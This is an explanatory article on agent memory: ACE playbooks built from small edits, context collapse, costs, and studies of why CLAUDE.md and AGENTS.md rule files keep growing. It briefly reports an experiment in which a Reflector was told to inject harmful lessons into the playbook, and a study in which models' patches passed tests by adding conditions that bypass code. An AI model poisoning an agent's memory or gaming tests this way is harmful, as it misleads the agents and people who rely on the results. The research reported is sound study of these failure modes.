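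Folding gave the best results for every model on both sets of problems. Compaction fell below the baseline in two of the six combinations of model and problem set. The two methods used about the same amount of context, so saving space can't explain the difference. Tam and colleagues attribute it to access to past attempts. Folding kept an average of 42 attempts in view, compared with 6.2 for the baseline, while compaction merged older attempts into a summary that couldn't preserve them all. In the first tenth of each run, when there was little history to lose, all three methods improved on their best results at about the same rate.

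Unlike compaction, folding keeps the digests separate and lets the agent reopen the originals. The experiment can't show which difference matters more. Its memory also started empty for each problem and held only records of attempts at that problem, unlike a playbook that later sessions inherit. Still, Claude Code's automatic memory has a layout similar to folding. If Claude rewrites an overlong index badly, the notes survive, although a later session may not know to open them.

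### When short guidance is enough

Some tasks don't need a detailed playbook. Zhang, Hu and colleagues concede that HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, often benefits more from concise instructions on how to find and combine evidence than from a long playbook, and that the Game of 24 may need only one reusable rule. Dynamic Cheatsheet reports a result consistent with this, since nearly all of GPT-4o's improvement on the Game of 24 came from one stored program. Shortening that playbook would have done no harm as long as the program was kept.

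Keeping everything can be worse than summarising. Suzgun and colleagues also tried giving the model the complete record of earlier problems and answers. On the 2024 mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27% with the full record and 50% with the curated list. GPT-4o scored 13% with the full record, below its 20% with no memory.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found the opposite on WebShop, a simulated online shop. As the number of examples behind the written lessons grew from 8 to 128, the agent's score fell from 0.64 to 0.20, no better than with no memory, while raw records of the same examples remained useful. The quality of the records probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhang, Lin and colleagues deliberately used records of useful experience, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history consisted largely of mistakes because it got most of the competition problems wrong.

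Condensing isn't harmful in itself, either. In Zou's experiment with clean conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 76% of questions about the previous ten days from its condensed memory, compared with 14% when the same space held only the most recent messages. Its recall of older material did not trend downward over the ten nights. But each night the model added, updated or merged separate items instead of rewriting the whole memory, and by the end it had room for 117,000 tokens, more than six times the length of the AppWorld playbook before its collapse. Zou did not test whole rewrites, so the experiment can't show how much of that recall depended on keeping the items separate.

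## How does a playbook built from small edits work?

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) stores a playbook as a list of separate entries. After each task, a model writes only the new entries, and ordinary code adds them to the existing list. Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed ACE this way to prevent context collapse.

### What happens after each task

ACE divides the work between three roles. In the main experiments one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played all three, so that a stronger model couldn't pass its own knowledge to a weaker one through the playbook. One round has four steps:

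1. The *Generator* attempts a task with the playbook in its context window, and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. The *Reflector* studies the attempt along with any feedback, such as an error message, a test report or the correct answer. It identifies the mistake and its cause, and puts the lesson into words. It may go over the same attempt several times.
3. The *Curator* compares the lesson with the playbook and proposes short new entries for anything missing.
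4. Ordinary code gives each new entry an identifier, adds it to the playbook, and updates the counters on the old entries.

```
attempt, used = Generator(task, playbook)
lesson, tags  = Reflector(attempt, feedback, used)
additions     = Curator(lesson, playbook)
new playbook  = playbook + additions   (counters updated from tags)
```

Unlike Dynamic Cheatsheet, ACE carries the old playbook into the new one regardless of what the Curator writes, so a poor reply from the Curator can add a useless entry but can't delete a good one.

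The Reflector's instructions include an example from AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. An agent had to add up payments involving its user's roommates. It searched the payment descriptions for words like "rent" and got 79, but the correct total was 1,068. The lesson is to look up the roommates in the phone's contacts. In the matching example for the Curator, this lesson becomes a playbook entry about always identifying people from the right app.

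ACE can learn offline or online. Offline, it builds the playbook from a set of training tasks, going through them up to five times, and is then tested with the playbook fixed. Online, it attempts each test task with the current playbook and then updates the playbook, with no separate training period.

The prompts differ a little from the general description. For FiNER, a benchmark on financial reports, the Generator only lists the entries it found relevant, and the Reflector labels each of them helpful, harmful or neutral. The AppWorld prompt includes the same labeling instruction for the Reflector, but its output format has no field for the labels. The counters may therefore have had little effect on the AppWorld results.

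### One entry through three tasks

In ACE's public code, each entry has an identifier, two counters and a short text. The identifier begins with an abbreviation for the playbook section, such as "mis" for common mistakes. The following invented example uses the same format.

In the first task, an agent at the ferry company has to find the 00:30 boat on Saturday morning. It looks in Saturday's timetable, doesn't find the boat, and reports that there is no such sailing. A test fails. The Reflector works out that the port lists the boat under Friday, and the Curator proposes an entry. The code adds it with both counters at zero:

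```
[mis-00012] helpful=0 harmful=0 :: A sailing after midnight
            belongs to the previous day's timetable.
```

In the second task, another agent has to list Friday's last departures. It uses the entry, includes the 00:30 boat, and passes the test. The Reflector labels the entry helpful:

```
[mis-00012] helpful=1 harmful=0 :: A sailing after midnight
            belongs to the previous day's timetable.
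```

The third task is to print tickets. The agent applies the entry again and puts Friday's date on a ticket for a boat that leaves on Saturday. The test fails because tickets have to show the calendar date. The Reflector labels the entry harmful, and the Curator proposes a second one:

```
[mis-00012] helpful=1 harmful=1 :: A sailing after midnight
            belongs to the previous day's timetable.
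[mis-00013] helpful=0 harmful=0 :: Print the calendar date on
            tickets, including for sailings after midnight.
```

A person editing the file would probably have narrowed the first entry to cover only looking up sailings. ACE leaves its wording alone and puts the exception in a separate entry, so the next agent has to read both and combine them. The counters show that the first entry has helped once and misled once, but not that it is reliable for timetables and wrong for tickets.

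### Removing near-duplicates

Suppose a fourth task leads the Curator to add "Look for boats that leave after midnight under the day before". This repeats the first entry in different words, so a search for identical text wouldn't find the duplicate. ACE's clean-up step converts each entry into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists. This step can run after every update or only when the playbook no longer fits in the context window.

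The public code calls this step the bulletpoint analyzer. It is off by default, and its default threshold for treating two entries as similar is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it is on, according to *ACE*, a review of the source code by the knowledge-base project Commonplace, a language model writes one entry to replace each group of similar ones, and the code keeps the first entry's identifier and adds up the counters. If the first entry had one helpful use and one harmful use, and its duplicate had two helpful uses, the merged entry would show three helpful uses and one harmful use.

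This step brings back a small version of the problem ACE was designed to avoid, because a model is again replacing old text with new. The damage is limited to the group being merged, but a rule and its exception often use nearly the same words, so the code may group them together. If it grouped the entries about timetables and tickets, the model could easily drop the distinction between them.

### Results on AppWorld

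Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared ACE on AppWorld with two other ways of using the training tasks. One put worked examples in the prompt. The other was GEPA, a prompt optimiser that has a model write new versions of a prompt, tests them, and keeps the best. AppWorld has an easier and a harder set, and for each it measures the share of tasks completed and the share of scenarios (groups of related tasks) in which the agent completed every task.

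| Method, with DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tasks completed, easier set | Tasks completed, harder set | Average of all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 63.7 | 41.5 | 42.4 |
| Worked examples | 64.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| GEPA | 64.9 | 46.0 | 46.4 |
| ACE, correct answers available | 76.2 | 57.3 | 59.4 |
| ACE, no correct answers | 75.0 | 54.4 | 57.2 |

"Correct answers available" means that the Reflector could consult a working solution to each training task, though the agent never had solutions to the test tasks. ACE still improved the score by 14.8 points without any solutions, compared with 17.0 points with them, because an AppWorld agent works by running code, and the Reflector can learn a lot from whether that code succeeds.

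Learning online gave similar results. An agent that began with an empty playbook averaged 56.1, and one that began with a playbook built offline averaged 59.5.

The improvement was smaller with other models. On the easier set, ACE with correct answers raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average by 17.0 points but GPT-5.1's by 6.0, from 54.2 to 60.2. GPT-5.1 did slightly better without the answers, at 61.3. GPT-OSS-120B's average across both sets rose from 34.6 to 40.5. ACE also raised DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on DDXPlus, a test of medical diagnosis, from 75.2 to 90.2, while GEPA reached 76.4. On questions that require writing database queries, ACE scored 52.9 and GEPA 52.2, compared with 47.8 for the base model.

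### Which parts of the design matter

The researchers also removed parts of ACE to measure how much each contributed. The full system averaged 59.4 on AppWorld. Going through the training tasks only once lowered the average to 56.8, and also removing the separate Reflector lowered it to 55.1. Repeated passes and the Reflector both seem to help, but most of the 17-point improvement remained without them.

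Small edits helped ACE much more than rewriting the playbook did. On the easier set, ACE averaged 70.3 with small edits and 56.9 with rewriting, which was only 3.6 points above the base agent's 53.3. This is the best evidence for the central idea because it compares two versions of the same system, rather than ACE and a rival with different prompts.

More rounds of reflection on each attempt helped up to a point. On the easier set, the average score was 61.3 with one round, 65.8 with three, 67.6 with five and 65.2 with ten. The drop from five rounds to ten is small enough to be chance. Differences of a few points between single runs probably don't mean much. On FiNER, for instance, ACE scored 77.0 when it treated entries as duplicates at 50% similarity, 73.9 at 70% and 78.6 at 90%, and there is no obvious reason for the middle setting to be the worst.

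### What it costs

Building an AppWorld playbook took ACE about 2.6 hours, compared with 15 hours for GEPA. When learning online on FiNER, ACE took 1.5 hours and spent $2.90 on tokens, while Dynamic Cheatsheet took 18 hours and spent $17.70. Writing a few new entries is much quicker than writing out a long document after every question.

In a more detailed count for AppWorld, ACE read 39.3 million tokens while building the playbook, and GEPA read 204.1 million, including 139.1 million to test candidate prompts. But for this count ACE went through the training tasks once, with one round of reflection, while the version that scored 59.4 could go through them up to five times. If each pass used about the same number of tokens, five passes would use roughly 196 million, nearly as many as GEPA.

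Using the finished playbook is also more expensive than working without one. The ACE agent read an average of 366,000 tokens per task, compared with 172,000 for the base agent, because the playbook is part of the input every time the agent calls the model. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored in a cache. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of ACE's input tokens were cached, which cut the cost of input by 82.6% compared with paying full price for the same tokens. The base agent would benefit from caching too, so this figure doesn't show how much extra the playbook costs.

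### Dependence on feedback

The FiNER task is to label numbers in company reports with one of 139 categories. An agent that picks the wrong category gets no error message, and the answer may look reasonable. If the Reflector doesn't have the correct answer, it has to judge whether the Generator was right, and it can record a mistake as a lesson to follow.

With DeepSeek-V3.1, a playbook built offline with the correct answers raised accuracy from 70.7 to 78.3. Without the answers, accuracy reached only 71.1. When ACE learned online without them, accuracy fell to 67.3, lower than with no playbook. Dynamic Cheatsheet fell to 68.3 under the same conditions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that misleading signals can pollute the playbook when feedback is unreliable.

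The fall below the base model did not happen with the other three models they tested:

| FiNER accuracy | No playbook | Offline, with answers | Offline, without answers | Online, without answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.6 | 73.8 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5 | 64.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |

Losing the correct answers reduced the benefit for all four models, though only slightly for Llama. Outright harm is possible, but on this evidence it isn't the usual result.

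Some tasks provide enough feedback to build a useful playbook without correct answers. On Formula, a set of financial calculations, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 67.5 with no playbook, 85.5 with one built from correct answers and 83.0 with one built without them. A model can recheck a calculation more easily than a choice between two similar accounting categories, which may explain the difference from FiNER.

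ACE may not help even when the agent can run code. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ACE online without correct answers, using GPT-5.4 on 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. On AppWorld, ACE averaged 39.1 over three task orders, compared with 44.6 without a playbook. The three scores varied a lot, and 50 tasks give ACE little chance to learn, so this is weak evidence that the playbook hurts performance. But the test did not reproduce the large gains ACE made on AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1.

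### Poor and harmful reflections

ACE still works fairly well with a weaker Reflector. With DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other two roles, it scored 76.6 on FiNER with GPT-OSS-120B as the Reflector, 78.3 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 78.5 with GPT-5.1.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues then used a Reflector with explicit instructions to produce harmful lessons, and varied how often it replaced the normal one:

| Harmful reflections | FiNER accuracy |
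|---|---|
| None | 78.3 |
| Every 100 steps | 78.2 |
| Every 25 steps | 77.8 |
| Every 10 steps | 77.0 |
| Every 5 steps | 76.1 |
| Every step | 66.7 |
| No playbook | 70.7 |

When one in five reflections was harmful, the model still scored 5.4 points higher with the playbook than without it. Its score fell below the base model's only when every reflection was harmful.

The result is reassuring about occasional errors, but the playbook that scored 78.3 was built with correct answers. The good lessons in this test were therefore unusually good, and they outnumbered the harmful ones in every condition except the last. A Reflector without answers may get an accounting category wrong in the same way each time it comes up, leaving no good lessons on that category to outweigh the bad ones. That may be why DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 67.3 when it learned online without answers, close to its score under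 constant sabotage.

### Why bad entries stay

Small edits prevent collapse because adding an entry leaves all the others in place, including any that are false or obsolete. After a thousand tasks, the playbook still contains everything the Curator has added, unless a separate step has removed something.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a step in the design that merges and prunes entries once the playbook reaches a set length. On FiNER, a limit of 10,000 tokens worked as well as one of 100,000 (78.6 versus 78.3). The researchers also suggest using the counters to filter out entries that seem harmful.

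The public code does much less. According to the *ACE* review, the code only adds entries, although the Curator's replies may also contain instructions to update, merge or delete them. Statistics based on the counters go into the Curator's prompt, but the code never removes an entry because of a high harmful count. The token budget, 80,000 by default, is also only a number in the prompt. The review covers one version of the code, but Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) also report in *Counterfactual Distillation* that the implementation only appended entries, without effective pruning. They capped the playbook at 100 entries to stop it from taking up too much of the context window.

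With that cap, ACE had small and mixed effects. Ge and colleagues tested it in four simulated environments with two small models that they had already trained for the tasks. The success rate rose in five of the eight combinations of environment and model, by up to 3.2 points, and fell in the other three, by up to 3.1. The cap limits the playbook's length without selecting the best hundred lessons. If the code stops adding lessons at the limit, the playbook will contain only the first hundred the agent learned.

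A playbook with no size limit can become unusable. In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of ACE that could only add entries, with duplicate removal switched off, for 1,000 training steps on FiNER. The playbook grew to 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. Accuracy on separate validation questions peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps and ended at 6.85%. By the end, 72% of responses contained no answer that the scoring program could find, up from 18% at the peak. The small model they used, Qwen3-4B, seems to have become unable to follow its basic instructions with so much text in the prompt, though bad advice may also have contributed. Nguyen and colleagues note that they switched off duplicate removal deliberately, so this was not a test of ACE's full design.

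A larger model can have the same problem. Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *RIZZ*, tested ACE with Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a context window of 200,000 tokens. On StreamBench, a benchmark of learning from a stream of tasks, the playbook grew past 130,000 tokens. The agent scored 0.172 and the run cost $292, while the same model with no memory scored 0.601 and cost $8. On another benchmark, TRACE, the playbook exceeded the context window and the score fell from 0.637 to 0.047. ACE did slightly better than no memory on a set of customer-service tasks (0.370 compared with 0.352). Goel and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but a playbook too long for the context window would fail regardless of who ran the test.

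In offline training, ACE's public code saves the playbook that did best on the validation questions as well as the final one, so a user could undo this kind of decline by going back to the version from step 150. Online learning has no such safeguard, because each new task uses the current playbook.

Accurate entries can also hurt performance if they are irrelevant to the task. When Yan and colleagues gave each of their six benchmarks its own playbook, GPT-5.4 averaged 47.1 with ACE, compared with 45.8 without it. With one playbook for all six, the average was 44.5 when the benchmarks came one after another and 42.4 when their tasks were shuffled together. An agent using a shared playbook to answer a telephone customer has to read advice on fixing software, even though that advice is of no use for the task.

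Adding a lesson also doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop making the mistake. In a run of 500 Formula tasks, Nguyen and colleagues counted 142 failures and found that 115 were followed by at least one similar failure. They judged similarity by comparing embeddings of the error descriptions. They had no matching count for an agent without a playbook, so the lessons may have prevented some repeats, though clearly not all.

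Separate entries make manual correction easier, since a person can delete a wrong entry without touching the rest. Finding the wrong entry is harder because, according to the *ACE* review, only the run's logs record which task or reflection an entry came from. The review also found that the numbering restarts at 1 when a user loads an existing playbook, so two entries could have the same identifier.

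The counters are especially unhelpful when a rule goes out of date. Suppose the entry about sailings after midnight has helped 40 times and never misled an agent, and then the port starts listing those boats under the calendar day. The entry is now wrong every time, but its counts are still 40 helpful and 0 harmful. Nguyen and colleagues built a version of ACE that can delete entries, but only when the harmful count exceeds the helpful count by at least four. The entry would have to mislead the ferry company's agents 44 times before it could be deleted.

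## Why do rule files keep growing?

A CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file can grow much like an append-only playbook, even though anyone working on the project can delete lines from it. *Rule accretion* is the growth of a rule file because people and agents add rules faster than they remove them. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions in CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and Copilot files across 1,867 public GitHub repositories, identifying the commit that added each instruction and the commit, if any, that removed it. The results include instructions written by people and by agents, without separating the two.

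### How much the files grow

On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life (up 226%), while the instructions became only slightly longer. Outside large rewrites, each commit added a net 4.7 instructions.

A minority of fast-growing files accounts for much of that average. The median file ended its history with only about 19% more instructions than it started with, and 27% of repositories ended with fewer. The median file ended with 39 instructions, and one in ten had about 131 or more.

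These growth figures cover only files with more than one version. Many files never change, so growth is a problem in the files that people and agents actively maintain. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that half of 155 AGENTS.md files had not changed since they were created. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), 58% of 6,145 agent configuration files had only one commit, though two-thirds of the 6,145 files were less than six months old.

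Coding agents' pull requests added 4,297 headings to rule files and removed 1,099, according to a count by Shanto and colleagues. Additions outnumbered deletions in all 16 topics.

### Most rules disappear in rewrites

Rules are usually removed many at a time. Chakrabarti defines a rewrite as a commit that removes at least three-quarters of a file's instructions, and found that rewrites accounted for 67.2% of all removals. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12. Individual deletions removed about 16% of all the instructions in the study.

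People don't usually explain these rewrites. In 1,018 commit messages, they mentioned 5% of the time that the file had grown too long or needed trimming, and never that it had stopped working. The study treats rewrites as a response to growth, which is plausible, but most of the messages don't show whether that's right.

The files then start growing again. For 52 files with at least ten commits on each side of a rewrite, growth rose from 2.8% per commit before the rewrite to 4.8% afterwards. These percentages are a little misleading because the file is much smaller after a rewrite. The medians imply that a file with 100 rules just before a rewrite had gained 21 rules over the previous ten commits, was cut to 27 by the rewrite, and gained 12 over the next ten commits.

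In 111 files, the gain was 11 rules over the five commits before a rewrite and 18 over the five after, so files do seem to add rules faster soon after a rewrite. But when Chakrabarti counted any cut of a quarter or more as a rewrite, growth was no longer faster afterwards. There is strong evidence that files regrow, but whether they regrow faster depends on how it is measured.

Some of the regrowth restores instructions that the rewrite cut. Of the additions that restated an instruction the file had once contained, 60% restored one that a rewrite had removed. People who cut most of a file at once probably remove some rules that the agents still need.

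### Why deleting a rule is harder than adding one

Rule files keep growing because people can add a rule easily but have little reason to risk deleting one. Suppose an agent at a ferry company runs two booking tests at once, and they overwrite each other's data. Someone who knows exactly what went wrong takes a minute to add "Run the booking tests one at a time" to the rule file. A year later, another programmer wonders whether the rule is still necessary. Keeping it makes every session slightly slower, but if she deletes it and she's wrong, tests will start failing for no obvious reason and people may blame her. The sensible choice is to leave it alone, and the same is true of most other old rules.

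She could remove the rule and see whether anything breaks, but rules can overlap. If another line tells agents to use a test command that already runs one test at a time, the failures would return only if she deleted both lines. To be certain about a file of *n* rules, she might have to test all 2ⁿ combinations. With 39 rules, the median in the study, that is about 550 billion. If somebody had written down the reason for the rule, she could check whether that problem still exists.

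Chakrabarti calls the resulting growth "catastrophic remembering", after catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities when it learns new ones. A rule stays in the file after the knowledge that would allow someone to delete it is gone.

The 2ⁿ figure is a worst case, and people can usually learn a lot from tests that take less work. In the experiment described below, Chakrabarti removed instructions one at a time to find out which were unnecessary. Most people won't do even that much work to check one line in a text file.

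### The growth formula

The *deletion hazard* of a rule is the chance that the next commit to the file deletes it, given that it has survived so far. The study measures a rule's age in commits to the file and leaves whole-file rewrites out of the calculation. File size then follows from three steps:

1. Each commit adds *A* new rules.
2. If *h*(*k*) is the hazard at age *k*, the share of rules that survive to age *a* is *S*(*a*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*a*)).
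3. After *t* commits, the file contains the survivors of every earlier batch, so its expected size is *A* × (*S*(0) + *S*(1) + … + *S*(*t* − 1)).

If the hazard is a constant *h*, the survival terms shrink towards zero and add up to 1/*h*, so the file settles at *A*/*h* rules. At that size, each commit deletes *h* × *A*/*h* = *A* rules on average, as many as it adds.

The result is different if old rules become ever safer from deletion. Chakrabarti assumes that the chance of recovering a rule's reason falls by a fixed proportion with each commit, which gives:

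*h*(*a*) = *s* × e^(−*ba*)

The fitted values are *s* = 0.072 and *b* = 0.222, so the hazard is about 5.8% at age 1, 2.4% at age 5 and 0.8% at age 10, halving about every three commits. Over an unlimited future, these hazards add up to about 0.29, so the survival share levels off at 74.5%. Under this model, about three-quarters of the rules are never individually deleted, and the file grows by about 0.745 × *A* rules per commit for as long as people keep adding them.

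As an illustration, suppose a file gains six rules with every commit and nobody rewrites it:

| Commits | Permanent rules, decaying hazard | Total size, decaying hazard | Total size, constant hazard of 5.8% | Total size, constant hazard of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 224 | 231 | 98 | 156 |
| 100 | 447 | 454 | 103 | 190 |

With a constant hazard of 5.8%, the file settles near 100 rules. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it applies the high hazard of a new rule to rules of every age. Chakrabarti fitted a constant hazard to the same data and got about 3%, at which the file would settle near 200 rules.

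Real files get rewritten, so they don't grow in a straight line forever. The 74.5% also depends on the shape of the hazard curve. If the hazard fell more slowly at high ages, every rule would eventually be removed. Of the five shapes in the study, the one in the formula fitted best, even when Chakrabarti varied the definition of a rewrite and the minimum length of a file's history. But the histories cover a limited number of commits, so the claim that some rules are never removed is still an extrapolation.

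### Other explanations for the falling hazard

Chakrabarti borrowed the method from research on written rules in organisations. In 1993 the sociologist Xueguang Zhou modelled changes to rules as random events whose likelihood depends on a rule's age. Martin Schulz found in 1998 that organisations create new rules less often as existing ones accumulate. Zhou, Schulz and James March brought this work together in *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000). Chakrabarti added the idea that a rule becomes harder to delete as people lose track of its purpose.

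Rule files don't show the slowdown that Schulz found. When a file doubled in size, additions per commit rose by about 10%. But as files went through more versions, a growing share of additions restated something the file had contained before.

One rival explanation is that rules go stale. Meir Lehman, who studied how programs change, argued in 1980 that software grows because the world around it changes. If people deleted rules as requirements expired, an old rule should be more likely than a new one to be deleted in a given period, but it is less likely. Old rules may still be inaccurate, but people aren't removing them as often as one would expect if they noticed when rules expired.

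Another possibility is that some rules are more fragile than others. Vague or mistaken rules might disappear early and leave the sturdier ones, so the average hazard would fall with age even if no individual rule became safer. Under the study's main method, a model of this kind fitted worse than a constant hazard. Under its second method, which pooled the repositories differently, the fragile-rule model came much closer to the fit of Chakrabarti's (0.54 compared with 0.66, where 1 is a perfect fit). Another test found that differences between files explained only 4.8% of the decline, but this is little evidence about differences between rules in the same file. The fragile-rule explanation is weaker than Chakrabarti's on this evidence, but not ruled out.

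The pattern could also arise because maintainers pay less attention to each rule as a file grows. If they had time to check only a fixed number of rules, the number of deletions per commit would stay flat, but it rose by about two-thirds when a file doubled in size. Since deletions did not fully double, reduced attention may explain part of the trend. However, the deletion hazard still fell with age after Chakrabarti accounted for file size.

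The study also found that an instruction's author was 1.33 times as likely to delete it as other contributors were. This fits the idea that authors remember why they wrote an instruction, but people may also hesitate to delete a colleague's instruction out of politeness.

The study doesn't fully exclude a simpler explanation. People often revise new text within a commit or two, while they are still working out what they want. This would make the hazard start high and fall quickly, even if everyone remembered every reason.

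The study also does not test whether language models are reluctant to delete things. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 200 coding tasks whose correct solution was only to delete code. The best model succeeded on 79%. Even when given the exact lines to remove, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on only 80.5%, because it deleted too much or added code. In ordinary bug fixes, 29% of the patches that passed their tests kept code that the human developer had removed and added a condition to bypass it. The equivalent in a rule file would be to keep a bad rule and add an exception.

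*More is More* (2024) found that most of the models it tested, like people, tended to add rather than remove on simple tasks such as evening up two towers of bricks. A general tendency to add could explain why rule files grow, but it would not by itself explain why a rule becomes less likely to disappear as it gets older.

### An experiment with hidden comments

Chakrabarti proposes that rule files have comments, as computer programs do. In a program, a comment explains a line of code to the next programmer and has no effect when the program runs. A comment in a rule file could similarly be visible to whoever maintains the file but hidden from the agent doing the work.

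Most rules don't include a reason. Chakrabarti's keyword search found phrases like "because" or "so that" in only 0.9% of the instructions, though it would have missed reasons worded differently. Files that had ever contained such a phrase were a third less likely to be rewritten, but people who write down reasons may also be more careful in other ways.

To test comments directly, Chakrabarti needed tasks with a known correct set of rules. IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks, supplies instructions that a program can check, such as using a certain word exactly five times. Chakrabarti hid those instructions and gave the agents only a general description of each task. Each round had four steps:

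1. A working agent wrote an answer using the current rules.
2. A program checked the answer against two of the hidden requirements.
3. If the answer failed, the program gave a vague complaint, such as that the number of sentences was wrong.
4. A new maintainer agent, with no memory of earlier rounds, could add or delete rules but not reword them.

In the main condition, the maintainer attached a comment to every change. This example is a shortened adaptation of one in the study's prompt:

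```
Use exactly four sections.
# round 6 | guess: four are required, because three
#   and five both failed
# for: "wrong number of sections", since round 2
# refuted if: that complaint returns
```

Later maintainers could read the comments, but the software removed them before the working agent saw the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both maintainer and working agent, so agents wrote all the rules in this experiment.

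After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, maintainers had an average of 6.6 rules without comments and 2.2 with them. IFEval's original instructions also averaged 2.2, so the claim that comments removed 99.3% of the excess refers to about four rules.

The shorter files did not improve the work. With or without comments, the answers met 44.0% of the hidden requirements by the end, up from 22–24% at the start. Answers produced with the original instructions met 85.6%. So the maintainers with comments ended up with the right number of rules, but many of those rules must have been wrong or incomplete. The vague complaints probably limited what any maintainer could learn.

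### What the controls show

A shorter run, with 64 tasks and 15 rounds repeated three times, separated the effects of writing comments and reading them. Chakrabarti compared each result with the smallest set of rules that still worked, which averaged 1.8:

| Comments | Rules at the end | Excess over the smallest working set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | +56.0% |
| Written, but never shown to later maintainers | 2.4 | +35.9% |
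| Replaced with comments from unrelated tasks | 1.8 | −0.2% |
| Written and read as intended | 2.0 | +12.7% |

Irrelevant comments produced the smallest files. Maintainers may have seen that a comment didn't match its rule and concluded that the rule was a mistake. But these files met 5.1 percentage points fewer of the requirements than the files with genuine comments, so some of what the maintainers deleted was useful. A small file is therefore weak evidence of good maintenance unless it still meets as many requirements.

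The other control with meaningless comments had a different outcome. In the 51-round run, maintainers who read generic comments from a fixed pool still ended with 5.3 rules. Apparently, some kinds of irrelevant comments encourage deletion without helping the maintainer choose what to delete, but not all kinds do.

Writing comments that nobody read afterwards accounted for nearly half of the reduction from 2.9 rules to 2.0. Having to state a reason may discourage maintainers from adding a rule on a hunch.

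The reduction also depended on the format, and almost all of it disappeared when maintainers wrote free-form explanations instead of filling in set fields. Chakrabarti arrived at the final format with help from an automated search, after several others had failed. A team that only adds "because…" to its rules probably won't get the same result, though the explanations could still be useful to people.

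Without comments, rule files grew more when the model maintaining them was more capable. In a single run of 15 rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with 1.7 times as many rules as the original instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 with 3.1 times and Claude Opus 5 with 6.7 times. Comments reduced this growth for all three models, but clearly improved the work only for Opus, by 8.3 percentage points.

### Comments on more realistic rules

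Chakrabarti repeated the test for six rounds with requirements from real users' requests and with coding conventions, adding maintainers based on ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet:

| Excess over the original instructions | Users' requests | Coding conventions |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | +38.5% | +1.7% |
| Comments | +14.5% | −32.7% |
| ACE-style | +95.7% | +29.9% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | +305.7% | +101.0% |

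Comments produced the shortest files on both, with work of similar or better quality. The comparison is a little unfair to the other two systems because they store advice that an agent can ignore when it doesn't apply, while the agents here had to follow every rule.

The last test used 11 real rule files that their maintainers had later rewritten. A model read each project's history up to the rewrite and reconstructed a reason for every instruction. Another model then pruned the old file, with or without access to those reasons, and two models judged how well an agent followed the project's later rules.

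| Version of the file | Average instructions | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The study's reported 17.7% improvement compares 44.2% with the 37.5% after the maintainers' rewrite. The improvement over leaving the old file alone is only 2.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 11 files and one run. The comparison with pruning without comments is more informative, because the same model removed more instructions and did less damage when it had comments giving the reasons for them.

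None of these experiments included rules that matter only occasionally, like the one for loading the ferry company's winter timetable. A maintainer who sees no failures for months could decide that such a rule is unnecessary, even if it has a good comment. Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting safety rules from them.

### What accumulates in the files

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, looked at what the surplus consists of. In software engineering, a *smell* is a sign that something may be wrong. They collected six from 14 articles and guides, then looked for them in the rule files of 100 popular projects. A language model made the first pass for four of the smells, and one of the researchers checked its findings:

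| Smell | What it means | Files, after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Repeats style rules that automatic tools already enforce | 58 |
| Context bloat | Has 200 lines or more | 42 |
| Skill leakage | Includes instructions for rare tasks, which belong in a skill | 29 |
| Init fossilization | Has never changed since its creation | 24 |
| Conflicting instructions | Contains rules that contradict each other | 16 |
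| Blind reference | Points to a document without explaining its purpose | 14 |

The study reports at least one smell in 91 of the 100 files, but its headline totals include cases that the researcher rejected, so the true number may be a little lower. The definitions of the smells come from published advice, and under them even a short, accurate file that has never needed a change has a smell. The study didn't test whether the smells make agents perform worse.

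Still, the catalogue identifies some rules that people can delete without knowing their history. If a formatter already corrects indentation, an indentation rule is probably redundant, whatever prompted it. After the researchers collected their sample, the maintainers of Google's adk-python project moved its Python style guide from AGENTS.md to a skill.

Long files were also more likely to contain contradictions. Of the 16 files with confirmed conflicts, 13 had at least 200 lines. The rule file in inkline, a library of interface components, listed two different folders for new components. More rules can conflict in more ways, and a person adding a line to a long file is less likely to read the rest first.

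### Why developers add rules

In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 7,310 rules from 83 projects built with AI code editors such as Cursor and Kiro, and surveyed 99 developers. They sorted the rules into 25 categories, the largest of which were workflow conventions and testing. The developers rated system architecture the most important category, but it accounted for only 2.7% of the rules. Routine annoyances seem to prompt more rules than the decisions developers care about most.

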